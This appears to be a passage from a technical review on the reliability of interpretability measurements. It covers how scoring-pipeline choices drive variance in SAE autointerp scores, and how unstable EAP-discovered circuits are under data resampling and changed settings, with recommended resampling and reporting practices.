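Autointerp had a standard deviation of only 0.004 in the audit, but in July 2026 van der Ben and colleagues reported that choices in the scoring pipeline affect its scores more than the SAE's architecture does. They divided the variance in scores among the text corpus, the random draw of example passages, the model that writes the descriptions, the wording of the descriptions and the architecture. The first four together accounted for more variance than the architecture for every score on both models they tested. For simulation scores on Pythia 160M, the random draw alone accounted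 for 59% and the architecture for less than 7%. The architecture's largest share was 11%, for detection scores on Apertus 8B, where the corpus accounted for 50%.

The two results are compatible because Van der Ben and colleagues mostly studied the scores of individual latents, while the audit averaged over 1,000 latents. Chance variation in individual scores cancels out in an average, so architectures can still be compared even though architecture accounts for only a small share of the variance. On Pythia, Matryoshka and standard SAEs differed by 0.44 standard deviations on simulation, which is roughly three to five standard errors with the 100 to 267 latents used per condition. But the same two designs differed by only 0.01 standard deviations on fuzzing, so the conclusion depends on which score is used.

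Averaging over latents doesn't remove the effect of choices that shift all their scores together. The average simulation score on Pythia ranged from 0.57 to 0.71 across four corpora, so a score from a paper that used Wikipedia can't be compared with one from a paper that used code. Some of this variation may be legitimate, since a latent for programming syntax should behave differently on code. That explanation works less well for the Pile and C4, which are both collections of general text. The ten latents with the highest simulation scores on each overlapped less than chance would predict.

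Van der Ben and colleagues recommend repeating the scoring with new random draws before interpreting any difference. They treat results with caution if less than half of the variance comes from stable differences between latents, or if the overlap between the top latents is less than twice that expected by chance. Descriptions remained similar even when their scores changed a lot, so checking that descriptions stay similar cannot replace repeating the scoring. Papers should also report the corpus, how examples were selected, the number of draws and the explainer model. The experiments used one scorer model and one layer per network, so the exact percentages may differ elsewhere.

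### Circuits that change with the sample

Circuit discovery has the same problem, though its output is a set of edges rather than a number. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2025) measured how much a circuit changes when the data or settings change, using EAP and its variants on three tasks and three models.

Some of the variation is in the network itself. Exact patching of every edge in GPT-2 small showed that an edge's effect varied between prompts with a standard deviation of about half its mean. EAP's estimates were noisier, with a standard deviation that often exceeded the mean. Discovery methods average these effects and keep the edges above a cutoff, so a small change in an average can move an edge in or out of the circuit.

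Méloux and colleagues created 100 versions of each dataset by drawing prompts at random with replacement, and repeated the circuit search on each. Pairs of the resulting circuits had an average Jaccard index of 0.56. The average was 0.79 with new datasets from the same generator and 0.80 with paraphrased prompts.

Oddly, resampled prompts produced less stable circuits than new prompts did. A sample drawn with replacement contains only about 63% of the distinct prompts, so resampling may exaggerate the instability. The average for paraphrases also leaves out the simplest task, subject–verb agreement, so the three figures are hard to compare directly.

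Settings mattered even more. On the Greater-Than task in a small Llama model, one configuration produced a circuit of 28 edges and another produced a circuit of 10, with only three edges in common (a Jaccard index of 0.086). Yet the circuits gave a different answer from the full model on 19% and 20% of prompts, so this measure of faithfulness could not have been used to choose between them. The results for the Mary-and-John task are less informative because the circuits found in the same model were poor. All of them had at most 12 edges and gave a different answer from the full model on at least 69% of prompts.

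Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its average Jaccard index exceeds 0.8 over at least 100 resampled datasets. A single cutoff is hard to justify because the index weights all edges equally, so a circuit with a stable core would score lower if its less important edges changed between samples. Reporting how often each edge appears in the circuits found would show that core. Even an edge that appears every time may be wrong, since a biased method can make the same mistake on every sample. Researchers should therefore also run the resampling test on networks with known circuits.
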